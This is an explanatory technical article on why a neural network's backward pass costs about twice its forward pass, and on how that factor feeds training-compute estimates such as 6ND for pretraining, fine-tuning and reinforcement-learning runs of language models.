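# The 2:1 backward-to-forward FLOP ratio for estimating training compute

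## What the ratio measures and why it is close to two

The backward-forward ratio of a neural network is the amount of arithmetic in its backward pass divided by the amount in its forward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from an input. In the backward pass, which happens only in training, the computer works out how the network's error depends on each of its adjustable numbers. For most modern networks the ratio is close to 2:1. Training uses both passes, so training on a piece of data takes about three times as much arithmetic as just running the network on it. Forecasters and regulators rely on this factor of three when they estimate how much computation went into an AI system.

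In a 2021 post on the site of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla estimated the ratio of operations in a backward pass to those in a forward pass. They were collecting training compute totals for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Developers seldom publish these totals but often publish enough to calculate the compute for a forward pass, so Hobbhahn and Sevilla needed the ratio to estimate the rest. Through derivation and measurements on small networks, they found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, usually close to 2:1.

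A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own numbers (the weights, or parameters), adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, a loss function scores how far the final output is from the right answer. The backward pass starts from that score and goes back through the layers to find how the loss changes with each weight. These rates of change make up the gradient. The weight update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It happens once per batch of examples, after the computer has added up their gradients. The batch size is the number of examples in a batch, though for language models it is usually counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

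A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or a multiplication. Nearly all the work in a network consists of multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. One multiply-add is usually counted as two FLOP, and chip makers' figures for peak speed count it this way. But Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (programs that count a network's operations) count it as one, because the chip does it in a single instruction. Mixing the conventions makes a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two, but it doesn't affect the backward-to-forward ratio as long as both passes are counted the same way.

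### Counting one layer

If a layer in which every input feeds every output has p inputs and m outputs and processes a batch of n examples, the inputs form an n × p matrix A, the weights form a p × m matrix B, and the forward pass is the matrix product C = AB. Each of the n × m entries of C is a sum of p products, which takes p multiply-adds, or 2p FLOP (strictly 2p − 1, but the difference is conventionally ignored). The forward pass therefore takes 2npm FLOP.

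In the backward pass, the layer receives from the layer above it a matrix G, the same shape as C, which holds the change in the loss for a small change in each entry of C. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the chain rule to derive two further products. The first multiplies the layer's inputs by G and gives the gradient for the weights, which is all that this layer's weight update needs. The second multiplies G by the weights and gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below uses as its own G because its output was this layer's input.

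| Step | Product | Entries in the result | Multiply-adds per entry | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | AB | n × m | p | 2npm |
| Backward, gradient for the weights | AᵀG | p × m | n | 2npm |
| Backward, gradient for the input | GBᵀ | n × p | m | 2npm |

The three dimensions only change places, so the three products cost the same. That makes 4npm FLOP backward against 2npm forward.

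With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer has a million weights. Each example takes 2 million FLOP in the forward pass and 4 million in the backward pass, for a total of 6 million.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to an output. In the backward pass, it multiplies the output's gradient by the input to find how the weight should change, and by the weight to find how the input should change, which is passed to the layer below. That makes one multiply-add forward and two backward. The same count applies to each use of a weight in a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image recognition, where the same weight is used at many positions in the image. Chips also handle the two directions in the same way: NVIDIA's developer guide describes the forward pass and both gradient computations of a fully connected layer as matrix-matrix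 multiplications.

### The first layer and the small terms

The first layer of a network takes the data, such as an image, as its input. Training does not change the data, so the computer can skip the gradient for the input. That leaves only the product for the weights, so the ratio for that layer is 1:1.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work the first layer does. Hobbhahn and Sevilla write the ratio for a whole network as

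(first layer's forward FLOP + 2 × other layers' forward FLOP + weight update) / (first layer's forward FLOP + other layers' forward FLOP).

If the weight update is negligible and the first layer accounts for a share f of the forward FLOP, the ratio is 2 − f. It is 1.67 for a network with three layers that use equal compute, and 1.9 for one with ten. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (Iandola, 2016) tabulates the operations in each layer of Network-in-Network, an image classifier with 12 convolutional layers. A forward pass on 1,024 images takes 2.27 trillion FLOP, of which the first layer accounts for 216 billion, or 9.5%. The formula therefore gives a ratio of about 1.9, and multiplying the forward FLOP by three overstates training compute by about 3%.

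This small correction does not apply to language models. Their first step is to look up each token in a table of trainable weights (the embedding), which takes practically no arithmetic. The first layer that does substantial multiplication takes its input from the embedding, so the backward pass must compute both gradients for it, as for any other layer.

Activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, add very little computation. One example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and takes about one operation per output. The layer with 1,000 outputs therefore needs 1,000 operations for the ReLU in the forward pass, compared with 2 million for the matrix product, and another 1,000 in the backward pass. Iandola puts activation functions at "much less than 1%" of the computation in most convolutional networks. Biases, the constants that many layers add to their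 outputs, take just as little.

The weight update's share of the compute depends on the batch size. In its simplest form, the update multiplies each gradient by a step size and adds the result to the weight, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. For the example layer, this is 2 million FLOP per batch, regardless of batch size. Hobbhahn and Sevilla include the update in the backward pass. With a batch of one, the backward pass then takes 6 million FLOP and the forward pass 2 million, which gives the 3:1 ratio at the top of their range. With a batch of 1,000, the update adds only 2 million FLOP to the 4 billion in the rest of the backward pass, and the ratio is 2.001:1.

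### From the factor of three to 6ND

The example layer has pm weights and costs 2npm FLOP forward, so each weight costs 2 FLOP per example going forward, 4 going backward and 6 in total. Add up all the layers of a language model with N parameters, train it on D tokens, and the estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

This step assumes that each weight is used in one multiply-add per token, an assumption the factor of three does not need. It holds for the large matrices of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It fails for convolutional networks, which use each weight many times per image, so their training compute has to be estimated by counting the forward-pass FLOPs directly and multiplying by three.

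The formula became standard through *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and computation. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the forward pass at 2N FLOP per token plus a term for attention, in which the model compares a token with the other tokens in its context. Attention scores come from multiplying activations with each other, so the parameter count does not account for this computation. The ratio of the attention term to 2N is the context length divided by 12 times the width of the model. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, both used in their experiments, the ratio is about 5%. They dropped the attention term, took the backward pass as approximately twice the forward pass, and arrived at 6N FLOP per token.

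"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates the compute for a whole run as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of weight updates. The default run in the paper had 250,000 updates on batches of 512 texts with 1,024 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total. On that schedule, the largest model in the paper, with 1.5 billion parameters, would need 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The dataset held only about 23 billion tokens, so the run would go through it between five and six times. The D in 6ND has to count every pass, and using the size of the dataset instead would make the estimate too low by the same factor.

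Definitions of N also differ. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings, while Hoffmann and colleagues, in their 2022 study of the model Chinchilla, count all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two definitions. The choice makes little difference for a large model. With a width of 1,600 and 48 layers, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens adds about 80 million parameters to 1.5 billion. But Kaplan and colleagues also trained models with two layers and a width of 128, in which the token embeddings have about 16 times as many parameters as the rest of the model.

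### Where the factor came from

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that computing a function together with all its partial derivatives takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone, or three times if only multiplications and divisions count. The theorem covers any function that can be computed by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The result is surprising because the limit does not depend on the number of variables. The obvious way to get a gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the loss, which for a million weights takes a million extra forward passes. Kakade, in the course notes *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, teaches a version of the theorem with a factor of five that also allows functions such as exponentials and logarithms.

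The ceiling applies to all functions of this kind, whereas 2:1 is a count for layers made of matrix products. The ceiling also covers the function and the gradient together, so it should be compared with the factor of three; a ceiling of four would allow a backward-forward ratio of up to 3:1, even with no weight update. The two results agree once the mix of operations is known. Baur and Strassen show that if a function takes A additions and M multiplications between variable quantities, then 2A + M additions and 3M multiplications are enough to compute the function and its gradient. Matrix products use about as many additions as multiplications, and with A = M the total triples from 2M to 6M. The number of multiplications by constants only doubles. In the first layer the data are constants, so the operation count there doubles, which gives the 1:1 ratio again.

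People who train neural networks had published the factor by 2014. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) remark that training on an image takes roughly three times as long as testing on it, "one for forward propagation and two for backward propagation". They are describing time, not the amount of computation, and give no reason for the ratio. Iandola, who cites them, applied the rule to computation in his 2016 thesis and explained that the gradients for the weights and the gradients for the data each take as much computation as the entire forward pass.

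In "AI and Compute" (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI then used the factor to compare systems and estimate how fast the computation behind leading AI results was growing. When a paper gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass by 2 (each counts as two operations), by 3 to cover the forward and backward passes, and by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilization (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves), usually 33%. They used both methods when they could.

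Their main worked example is AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012. It needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image and trained on 1.2 million images 90 times over. Counting operations gave OpenAI 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The other route, two graphics chips running for five and a half days at 33% utilization, gave 0.0058. (The rounded inputs in the post actually multiply out to 0.0056 and 0.0057, so the agreement is if anything a little better than advertised.) Other systems came out further apart:

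| System | By counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | By chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The comparison tests the factor of three only weakly, even though the factor enters only the first column. With a factor of two, the count for AlexNet would have been 0.0036, which would have matched the chip-time estimate at a utilization of 21%. With a factor of four, the matching utilization would have been 41%. OpenAI had not measured AlexNet's utilization, and it warned that the chip-time method can easily be off by a factor of two. The agreement is good evidence that the estimates have the right order of magnitude, which was all OpenAI wanted from them, but it is too loose to distinguish a ratio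 of 2:1 from 1:1 or 3:1.

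## Hobbhahn and Sevilla's test on small networks

In Hobbhahn and Sevilla's formula, two things can move the ratio away from 2:1: the first layer's share of the forward FLOP and the size of the weight update. In their Epoch AI post they take each of these to its extremes, which gives four cases:

| | Large weight update | Negligible weight update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer does nearly all the work | 2:1 | 1:1 |
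| Other layers do nearly all the work | 3:1 | 2:1 |

"Large" here means that the update takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as it does in a fully connected network with a batch size of one. The update's share is smaller with larger batches and in convolutional layers, which reuse each weight. The 2:1 ratio in the top left is a coincidence, because the first layer needs only one of the two backward products and the update happens to take as much arithmetic as the omitted product.

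Under plain gradient descent, the factor of three is most wrong at the two extremes of the four cases. At a 1:1 backward-to-forward ratio, training takes twice the forward FLOP, so the factor overstates training compute by 50%. At 3:1, training takes four times the forward FLOP, so the factor understates training compute by 25%.

### What the formula predicts for their networks

Hobbhahn and Sevilla published the code for their networks, which makes it possible to work out what the formula predicts for each one. If all layers are fully connected and training uses plain gradient descent, the formula simplifies to

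ratio = 2 − f + 1/B,

where f is the first layer's share of the weights and B is the batch size. (This is a rearrangement of their formula; they do not write it this way.) The 1/B is the weight update's FLOP divided by the forward pass's.

Their LinearNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers and feeds it to a layer with 4,096 outputs, followed by layers with 128 and 10. The first layer has 616.6 million of the 617.1 million weights, so f is 0.999. OneNet has the same layers but only one input number. Its first layer has 4,096 of about 530,000 weights, so f is 0.008.

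ConvNet has two convolutional layers and a tiny fully connected one. Here f is the first layer's share of the forward FLOP, not its share of the weights. The first convolution has only 4,704 of the network's 105,696 weights, but on a 224 × 224 image it applies them at 112 × 112 positions, while the second applies its weights at only 28 × 28. The first convolution accounts for 3/7 of the forward FLOP, so the backward-to-forward ratio is 2 − 3/7, or about 1.57. Even with a batch of one, the weight update adds less than 0.001 to the ratio.

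| Network | f | Batch of 1 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 64 | Very large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinearNet | 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| OneNet | 0.008 | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| ConvNet | 0.429 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The measurements in the post follow this pattern. As the batch grows, LinearNet's ratio falls to 1:1 and OneNet's falls from about 3:1 to 2:1, while ConvNet's does not visibly change. LinearNet and OneNet are unusual designs that show the extremes. ConvNet is closer to a normal network, though very shallow, and the factor of three overstates its training compute by 17%.

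Adding layers removes most of this error. Hobbhahn and Sevilla also tested a version of the convolutional network with extra 3 × 3 convolutions in the middle, and found that the ratio starts well below 2:1 and approaches it as the number of extra layers grows. Working through their code for 224 × 224 images gives 1.57 with no extra layers, 1.86 with ten and 1.98 with 100. (The code actually runs one convolution repeatedly with the same weights. That makes no difference to the count, because the arithmetic depends on how often the network uses a weight.)

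Hobbhahn and Sevilla then measured the ratio for several ResNets, a widely used family of deep image classifiers, at different batch sizes. Some of the ratios differed from 2:1. They think this is because their measuring tool missed some operations.

### How they measured it

The tool was pyprof, a profiler from NVIDIA. Hobbhahn describes its faults in a companion study of how much of a chip's peak speed training uses. He trained 13 image classifiers, including five ResNets, four versions of VGG and AlexNet, on a Tesla P100 graphics chip in Google Colab, a free online service. Four other tools gave nearly the same FLOP count for a forward pass, but none of them could count the backward pass. Pyprof could, but it sometimes overcounted and sometimes undercounted.

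In some networks, the measured FLOP per image changed with the batch size, when it should have stayed the same. Hobbhahn looked at individual operations and found that the profiler gave some of them zero FLOP and counted others more than once. In the forward pass of VGG13, it counted one operation 16 times. He deleted the duplicates but could not restore the operations that the profiler had missed.

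The backward-to-forward ratio depended on the type of operation. It was 2:1 for convolutions and fully connected layers, and 1:1 for ReLU, pooling (which shrinks an image by taking the maximum or average of neighbouring values) and dropout (which sets random values to zero). For most of the 13 networks, the overall ratio was close to 2:1.

MobileNet and EfficientNet were the outliers. Both use inverted bottleneck layers, which expand the data into more channels, run a separate small filter over each channel and then reduce the number of channels again. Hobbhahn assumes that the profiler counted these layers incorrectly. He did not check this, but it seems right for the ratio, since each use of a weight in such a layer still takes one multiply-add forward and two backward.

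The measurements confirm that the software skips the gradient for the input in the first layer and computes both gradients in the others, which the algebra alone cannot establish. They are much weaker evidence on the weight update. Hobbhahn and Sevilla believed that the profiler left out the multiplication by the step size, so they added it themselves. This multiplication is half of the update, and without it OneNet's ratio at a batch size of one would have been about 2.5:1 rather than the 3:1 they report observing in practice.

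Hobbhahn and Sevilla also knew what answer to expect when they decided which of the profiler's entries were errors. I don't think they were careless, because they describe the corrections openly and say that they "cannot completely rule out a mistake".

### PyTorch's newer counter

Hobbhahn and Sevilla built their networks in PyTorch, a software library that has since gained a FLOP counter that covers the backward pass. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, the forum post that introduced it, explains that older counters worked from an incomplete record of what PyTorch had run. The new one intercepts each operation as it runs and calculates the FLOP from the dimensions of the arrays. On ResNet-18, the smallest of the standard ResNets, it counted the same FLOP for the first layer's backward pass as for its forward pass, which confirms the 1:1 ratio with separate code.

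The counter is now part of PyTorch. For each convolution, it counts the FLOP for the input gradient and the weight gradient separately, counting only the gradients that the run computes. PyTorch's tests check that, when the run computes both gradients, the counter counts exactly twice as many FLOP for a convolution's backward pass as for its forward pass.

One of these tests also helps explain why some ResNets diverged from 2:1. It runs ResNet-18 forward and backward on one image and also computes the gradient with respect to the image. The expected total is 10,884,440,064 FLOP, exactly three times the forward pass. Normal training skips the image gradient, which saves 236 million FLOP and lowers the ratio to 1.93. Even a perfect profiler would therefore have shown ResNet-18 slightly below 2:1, so missed operations need not explain all of the divergence.

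A published version of the counter's code also contains an error, which again affects MobileNet and EfficientNet. Some convolutions run a separate filter over each channel, but the formula for the weight gradient counts as if every input channel fed every output channel. For such a layer with 32 channels, this makes the weight gradient's FLOP count 32 times too high, and the layer's ratio comes out at 33:1 instead of 2:1. The tests include settings for convolutions that split up their channels but never pass them to the convolution, so they do not detect the error.

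PyTorch also has a separate profiler with an option to estimate FLOP, but a user reports in *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True* that it counts many operations as zero.

The newer counter therefore handles the backward pass correctly for ordinary convolutions and matrix products. But it applies the standard formula to each operation instead of measuring the additions and multiplications on the chip, and its developer confirms that it does not account for faster convolution methods that need fewer FLOP. Its agreement with Hobbhahn and Sevilla shows that they had the right list of operations, but the FLOP count for each operation still comes from algebra.

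### Adam and Muon

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use more elaborate optimizers. Adam, the best known, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to adjust the step size. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that Adam takes about 18 FLOP per weight, nine times as many as plain gradient descent. In the simplified formula, 1/B therefore becomes 9/B, so OneNet would have a ratio of about 11:1 with a batch size of one.

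A reader of the post disputed the count of 18 operations per weight for Adam's update. The count includes three operations for each of the two corrections that Adam makes to its running averages. Each correction divides by a number that is the same for every weight, so the computer can calculate that number once per update and then needs only one operation per weight. This lowers the total to 14. The reader has a point, but the difference hardly matters. With a batch of 1,000, the update adds 0.009 to the ratio if it takes 18 operations per weight and 0.007 if it takes 14.

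Muon, a newer optimizer, is a harder case because its update uses matrix products. It typically applies five rounds of three products each to the gradient of a weight matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each product takes 2 billion FLOP, so the update takes 30 billion, or 30,000 per weight. With a batch of 1,000 examples, the forward pass takes 2 billion FLOP and the two gradients take 4 billion. The update would therefore take five times as many FLOP as the forward pass and gradients combined, and counting it with the backward pass would make the ratio 17:1.

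Language models use much larger batches. With the 524,288 tokens per batch of the default run in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the same Muon update would add about 1% to training compute, and the ratio would be 2.03:1. But Muon uses more FLOP per weight in wider matrices, so a wider model needs a larger batch to keep the share that low. Adam's update accounts for less than a thousandth of a percent of training compute at this batch size.

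### FLOP and running time

Another reader objected that FLOP counts can be a poor guide to running time. In this reader's experience, hand-written gradient code takes two to three times as long as the original function, roughly in line with the FLOP count. But libraries that derive the gradient automatically typically took around ten times as long, at least as of five years earlier.

Sevilla replied that OpenAI's estimates from operation counts and from chip time had roughly matched. This does not fully answer the objection, because OpenAI assumed a utilization of about a third, and slow software is one cause of low utilization. A second reply is more convincing. Software overhead is a distraction when comparing methods regardless of hardware, but it is part of what one wants to measure when comparing how well particular chips perform.

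In the companion study, MobileNet and EfficientNet used only about 4% of the chip's peak speed. Hobbhahn again attributes this to the profiler miscounting FLOP. But utilization was also low when he took the forward FLOP from another tool and multiplied by three, so miscounting cannot be the whole explanation. These networks probably did run slowly for the amount of arithmetic they needed.

Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran a more direct test in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification*, training networks to classify sequences of measurements, such as heart recordings, on 112 datasets. One of their methods, direct random target projection, gives each hidden layer a fixed random signal that depends only on the correct answer, instead of passing an error back from layer to layer. The computer still calculates the gradient for the weights but not for the input,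 which removes one of the two backward products.

If the backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, Kapš and colleagues' method should cut training FLOP from three units to two. The total did fall by a third, from 2.34 × 10¹⁶ to 1.56 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but mean training time per dataset rose from 19.3 to 21.2 seconds. They attribute the slowdown to PyTorch's highly optimized code for the standard backward pass. Their method was faster only on sequences longer than about 700 time steps. Energy use fell by only 5%, although they describe the saving as proportional to the FLOP.

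Another method in the study, NoProp, trains each block of the network separately. It took the same number of FLOP as standard training of the same network, but 48% more time and 20% less energy. So even an exact FLOP count can be a poor guide to how long a run takes or how much energy it uses, at least for small networks like these.

The experiment is also relevant to a dispute in the comments about how general the rule is. One reader argued that the ratio should always be "3:1 in the limit" for dense networks, counting one operation per connection in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The reply was that those counts give 2:1, since three is the total. The same reader pointed out that training algorithms other than standard backpropagation could divide the work between the passes differently. Direct random target projection, for example, has a ratio of about 1:1.

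The ratio can fall below 1:1, the lowest in Hobbhahn and Sevilla's range, without a new algorithm. In one configuration that Kapš and colleagues tested, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights throughout training. Neither these layers nor any below them needed weight gradients, so the convolutional layers ran in the forward pass but added nothing to the backward pass.

So far, dropping a backward product has also reduced accuracy. Direct random target projection averaged an F1 score of 0.78 (on a scale of 0 to 1), compared with 0.84 for InceptionTime, a leading set of networks trained with standard backpropagation.

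## Training large language models

The first layer and the batch size changed the ratio in Hobbhahn and Sevilla's small networks, but they matter little in a language model. The number of weights each token uses, the context length, whether the software repeats part of the forward pass, and the amount of text the model generates during training matter more.

### Pretraining

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, is the case that 6ND describes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights, so the longest run took

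6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

with 4 × 10²⁰ in the forward pass and 8 × 10²⁰ in the backward pass.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that does not receive a token does no arithmetic for it in the forward pass, and none in the backward pass because it did not affect the loss through that token. The experts that receive the token need one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, like any other layer. The ratio therefore stays at 2:1, and the N in 6ND is the number of active parameters, those a single token uses.

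Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba reports about 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10²⁵, almost eleven times too much. No plausible error in the factor of three comes close to that. (The weight update does cover all 235 billion parameters, but only once per batch.)

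### Attention

The attention term, which 6ND leaves out, consists of the FLOPs for two products. For each token, the model multiplies a query vector by the key vectors of the tokens in its context, then uses the resulting scores to take a weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. Both products require more FLOPs as the context gets longer.

*How To Scale Your Model* gives the arithmetic in the two attention products as T/(8W) of that in the other matrix multiplications, where T is the context length in tokens and W is the width of the model. (The book writes D for the width, but here D is the number of training tokens.) With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens, which brings the total to 12ND.

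The 2:1 ratio also holds for the matrix products in attention. Queries, keys and values all come from trainable layers, so both inputs to each product need a gradient, and each forward product therefore requires two backward products. The estimate 6ND, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, is too low because it leaves out these attention products, but training compute is still three times forward compute.

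Kaplan and colleagues' version of the term, T/12W, is smaller because it counts half as much attention arithmetic per layer. That count is correct if the software skips the tokens after the current one, which a language model cannot use. Their layers also had fewer weights for the same width, which partly offsets the difference.

The T/8W rule assumes typical proportions, and small models can be far from typical. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues trained models of ten sizes on records of chess games, with a context of 1,024 tokens. The rule gives 8% for the largest model, which has a width of 1,536. But this model's attention heads are together twice as wide as the model, and a count from its published dimensions gives 20%, or 10% if the software skips later tokens. The same count for the smallest model, which has 5 million parameters, gives 62%, or 31% if later tokens are skipped.

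This matters somewhat for the results because Shen and colleagues use 6ND for all ten model sizes and compare them at equal compute. At the same nominal budget, training the smallest model took 19% to 35% more FLOPs than training the largest.

### Activation recomputation

The counts so far cover the operations that the gradient requires, but chips often execute more because memory is limited. To compute a weight's gradient, the software needs the layer's input from the forward pass, so it has to store these intermediate results (the activations) until the backward pass reaches the layer. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, which would have to store about 84 terabytes of activations for a batch of 4 million tokens.

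Activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, stores only some of the activations and repeats parts of the forward pass to recover the rest. *Transformer Math 101*, a 2023 guide from the research group EleutherAI, puts the extra work at no more than one full forward pass. With full recomputation, the chips execute 2ND FLOPs for the first forward pass, 2ND for the repeat and 4ND for the gradients. The total is 8ND, a third more than the 6ND that training requires without recomputation. By the guide's formulas, full recomputation on a single chip reduces the memory used for activations to at most a seventeenth of what they would otherwise need.

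The repeated forward pass runs during the backward pass, which makes the executed backward-to-forward ratio 3:1. EleutherAI counts it as part of the forward pass instead, which gives the same run a ratio of 1:1. The total is 8ND either way, so it is safer to compare totals than ratios.

Recomputation can require much less compute if the software saves the right intermediate results. For example, software that saves the output of every product involving a weight has to repeat only the two attention products and some minor operations between the layers. If attention adds 10% to the other matrix work, this raises the total from 6.6ND to 6.8ND, or by 3%.

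FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, works through the context in chunks and never stores the full table of scores, so it always recomputes them in the backward pass. The forward pass has two products, queries with keys and scores with values. The backward pass has the usual four gradient products, plus a repeat of queries with keys. It does not need to repeat scores with values because it can use the saved output of the attention step. The executed backward-to-forward ratio for attention is therefore 5:2, or 2.5:1.

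For a whole model, this makes little difference at ordinary context lengths. When attention adds 10% to the other matrix work, the ratio rises to 2.05:1. Even when the context length is eight times the model width, and attention is half of the required work, the ratio is 2.25:1 and the hardware executes 13ND FLOPs instead of 12ND.

### Fine-tuning with frozen weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If it updates all the weights, the arithmetic per token is the same as in pretraining. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 46,000 worked solutions to maths problems. The solutions average 4,200 tokens and the run went through them three times, so it processed 580 million tokens and used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

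Many developers fine-tune a model by freezing its pretrained weights and training a small number of new ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each frozen matrix has an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. The frozen weights need no gradients, but the backward pass still calculates the gradient for each layer's input because the adapters in lower layers depend on it. Skipping the weight gradients removes one of the two backward matrix products, which lowers the ratio to about 1:1 and the total to about 4ND.

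The adapter adds a little compute. For example, a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,000. Together they require 34.1 million FLOP per token in the forward pass and 34.6 million in the backward pass. The total of 68.7 million is 68% of the 100.7 million that full fine-tuning of the matrix would require. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, also concludes that LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning.

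The position of the trainable weights affects training compute as much as their number does. If a developer freezes the lower half of the layers and trains the upper half in full, the backward pass stops halfway down and takes 2ND instead of 4ND, so the total is again about 4ND. If only the last layer is trainable, the backward pass takes almost no compute and the total is barely above 2ND. Full activation recomputation raises the total for an ordinary LoRA run from 4ND back to 6ND.

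### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text. Most of the papers below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. The update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

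Generating a rollout uses only forward passes. The software keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new token takes about 2N FLOP. It does not keep the activations needed to compute gradients, so the training software runs the finished text through the model again, forward and backward, which takes another 6N FLOP per token. For this second run, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also assumes a backward-to-forward ratio of about 2:1.

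In reinforcement learning, generation and the training forward pass take 2N FLOP per token each and the backward pass takes 4N, so forward and backward work are equal. The total is 8N per token, the figure Limozin and colleagues use. In their shorter reinforcement learning run, the model generated eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts at each of 50 steps. At an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout, this comes to 215 million tokens and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half as much as the fine-tuning before it.

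Many runs also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A penalty (the KL term) keeps the trained model from drifting too far from it. Calculating the penalty requires running every rollout through the reference model, which adds a forward pass of 2N. Shen and colleagues therefore count 10N with a reference model and 8N without one.

Other papers count the same kind of step differently. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only 6N, for the training passes, although its settings include a KL term. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, get 8N by including the reference model and leaving out generation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts all the parts and gets 10N, or 12N if the software uses a separate forward pass to record how likely each token was before the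 update. *sGPO* (2026) also lists parts that add up to 10N, but uses 12N as a cautious upper bound.

| Source | Generation | Reference model | Training passes | Total per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | not counted | not counted | 6N | 6N |
| Limozin and colleagues | 2N | none used | 6N | 8N |
| Gan and Isola | not counted | 2N | 6N | 8N |
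| Shen and colleagues | 2N | 2N | 6N | 10N |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 2N | 2N | 6N | 10N |

If a run uses a reference model, the 6N estimate is 40% too low. This does not affect the main result of *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which is about how steeply test loss falls as compute grows. On logarithmic scales, a constant factor shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. The error would matter in a study like that of Shen and colleagues, who ask how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because it would make reinforcement learning appear to use less compute than it does.

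Gan and Isola use their count to give different training methods equal compute budgets. Some competing methods never compute a gradient, and for these the count of 2N per token is complete. The count for GRPO leaves out generation, which lets GRPO use 25% more arithmetic than its nominal budget. Their count for PPO, an older method, is 14N because PPO also trains a second model (the critic) to predict the scores. With generation, it would be 16N.

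### Discarded rollouts

All of these figures assume that the model trains on everything it generates. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a formula that drops this assumption:

FLOP = 2N × tokens sampled + 6N × tokens trained on.

Suppose a model generates 16 rollouts of equal length and trains on four of them. If one unit is the parameter count N times the number of tokens in a rollout, sampling takes 16 × 2 = 32 units of compute and training takes 4 × 6 = 24, for a total of 56. Counting only the training passes would miss more than half of the total. The backward pass accounts for 16 units and forward passes for the other 40, so the backward-to-forward ratio is 0.4:1.

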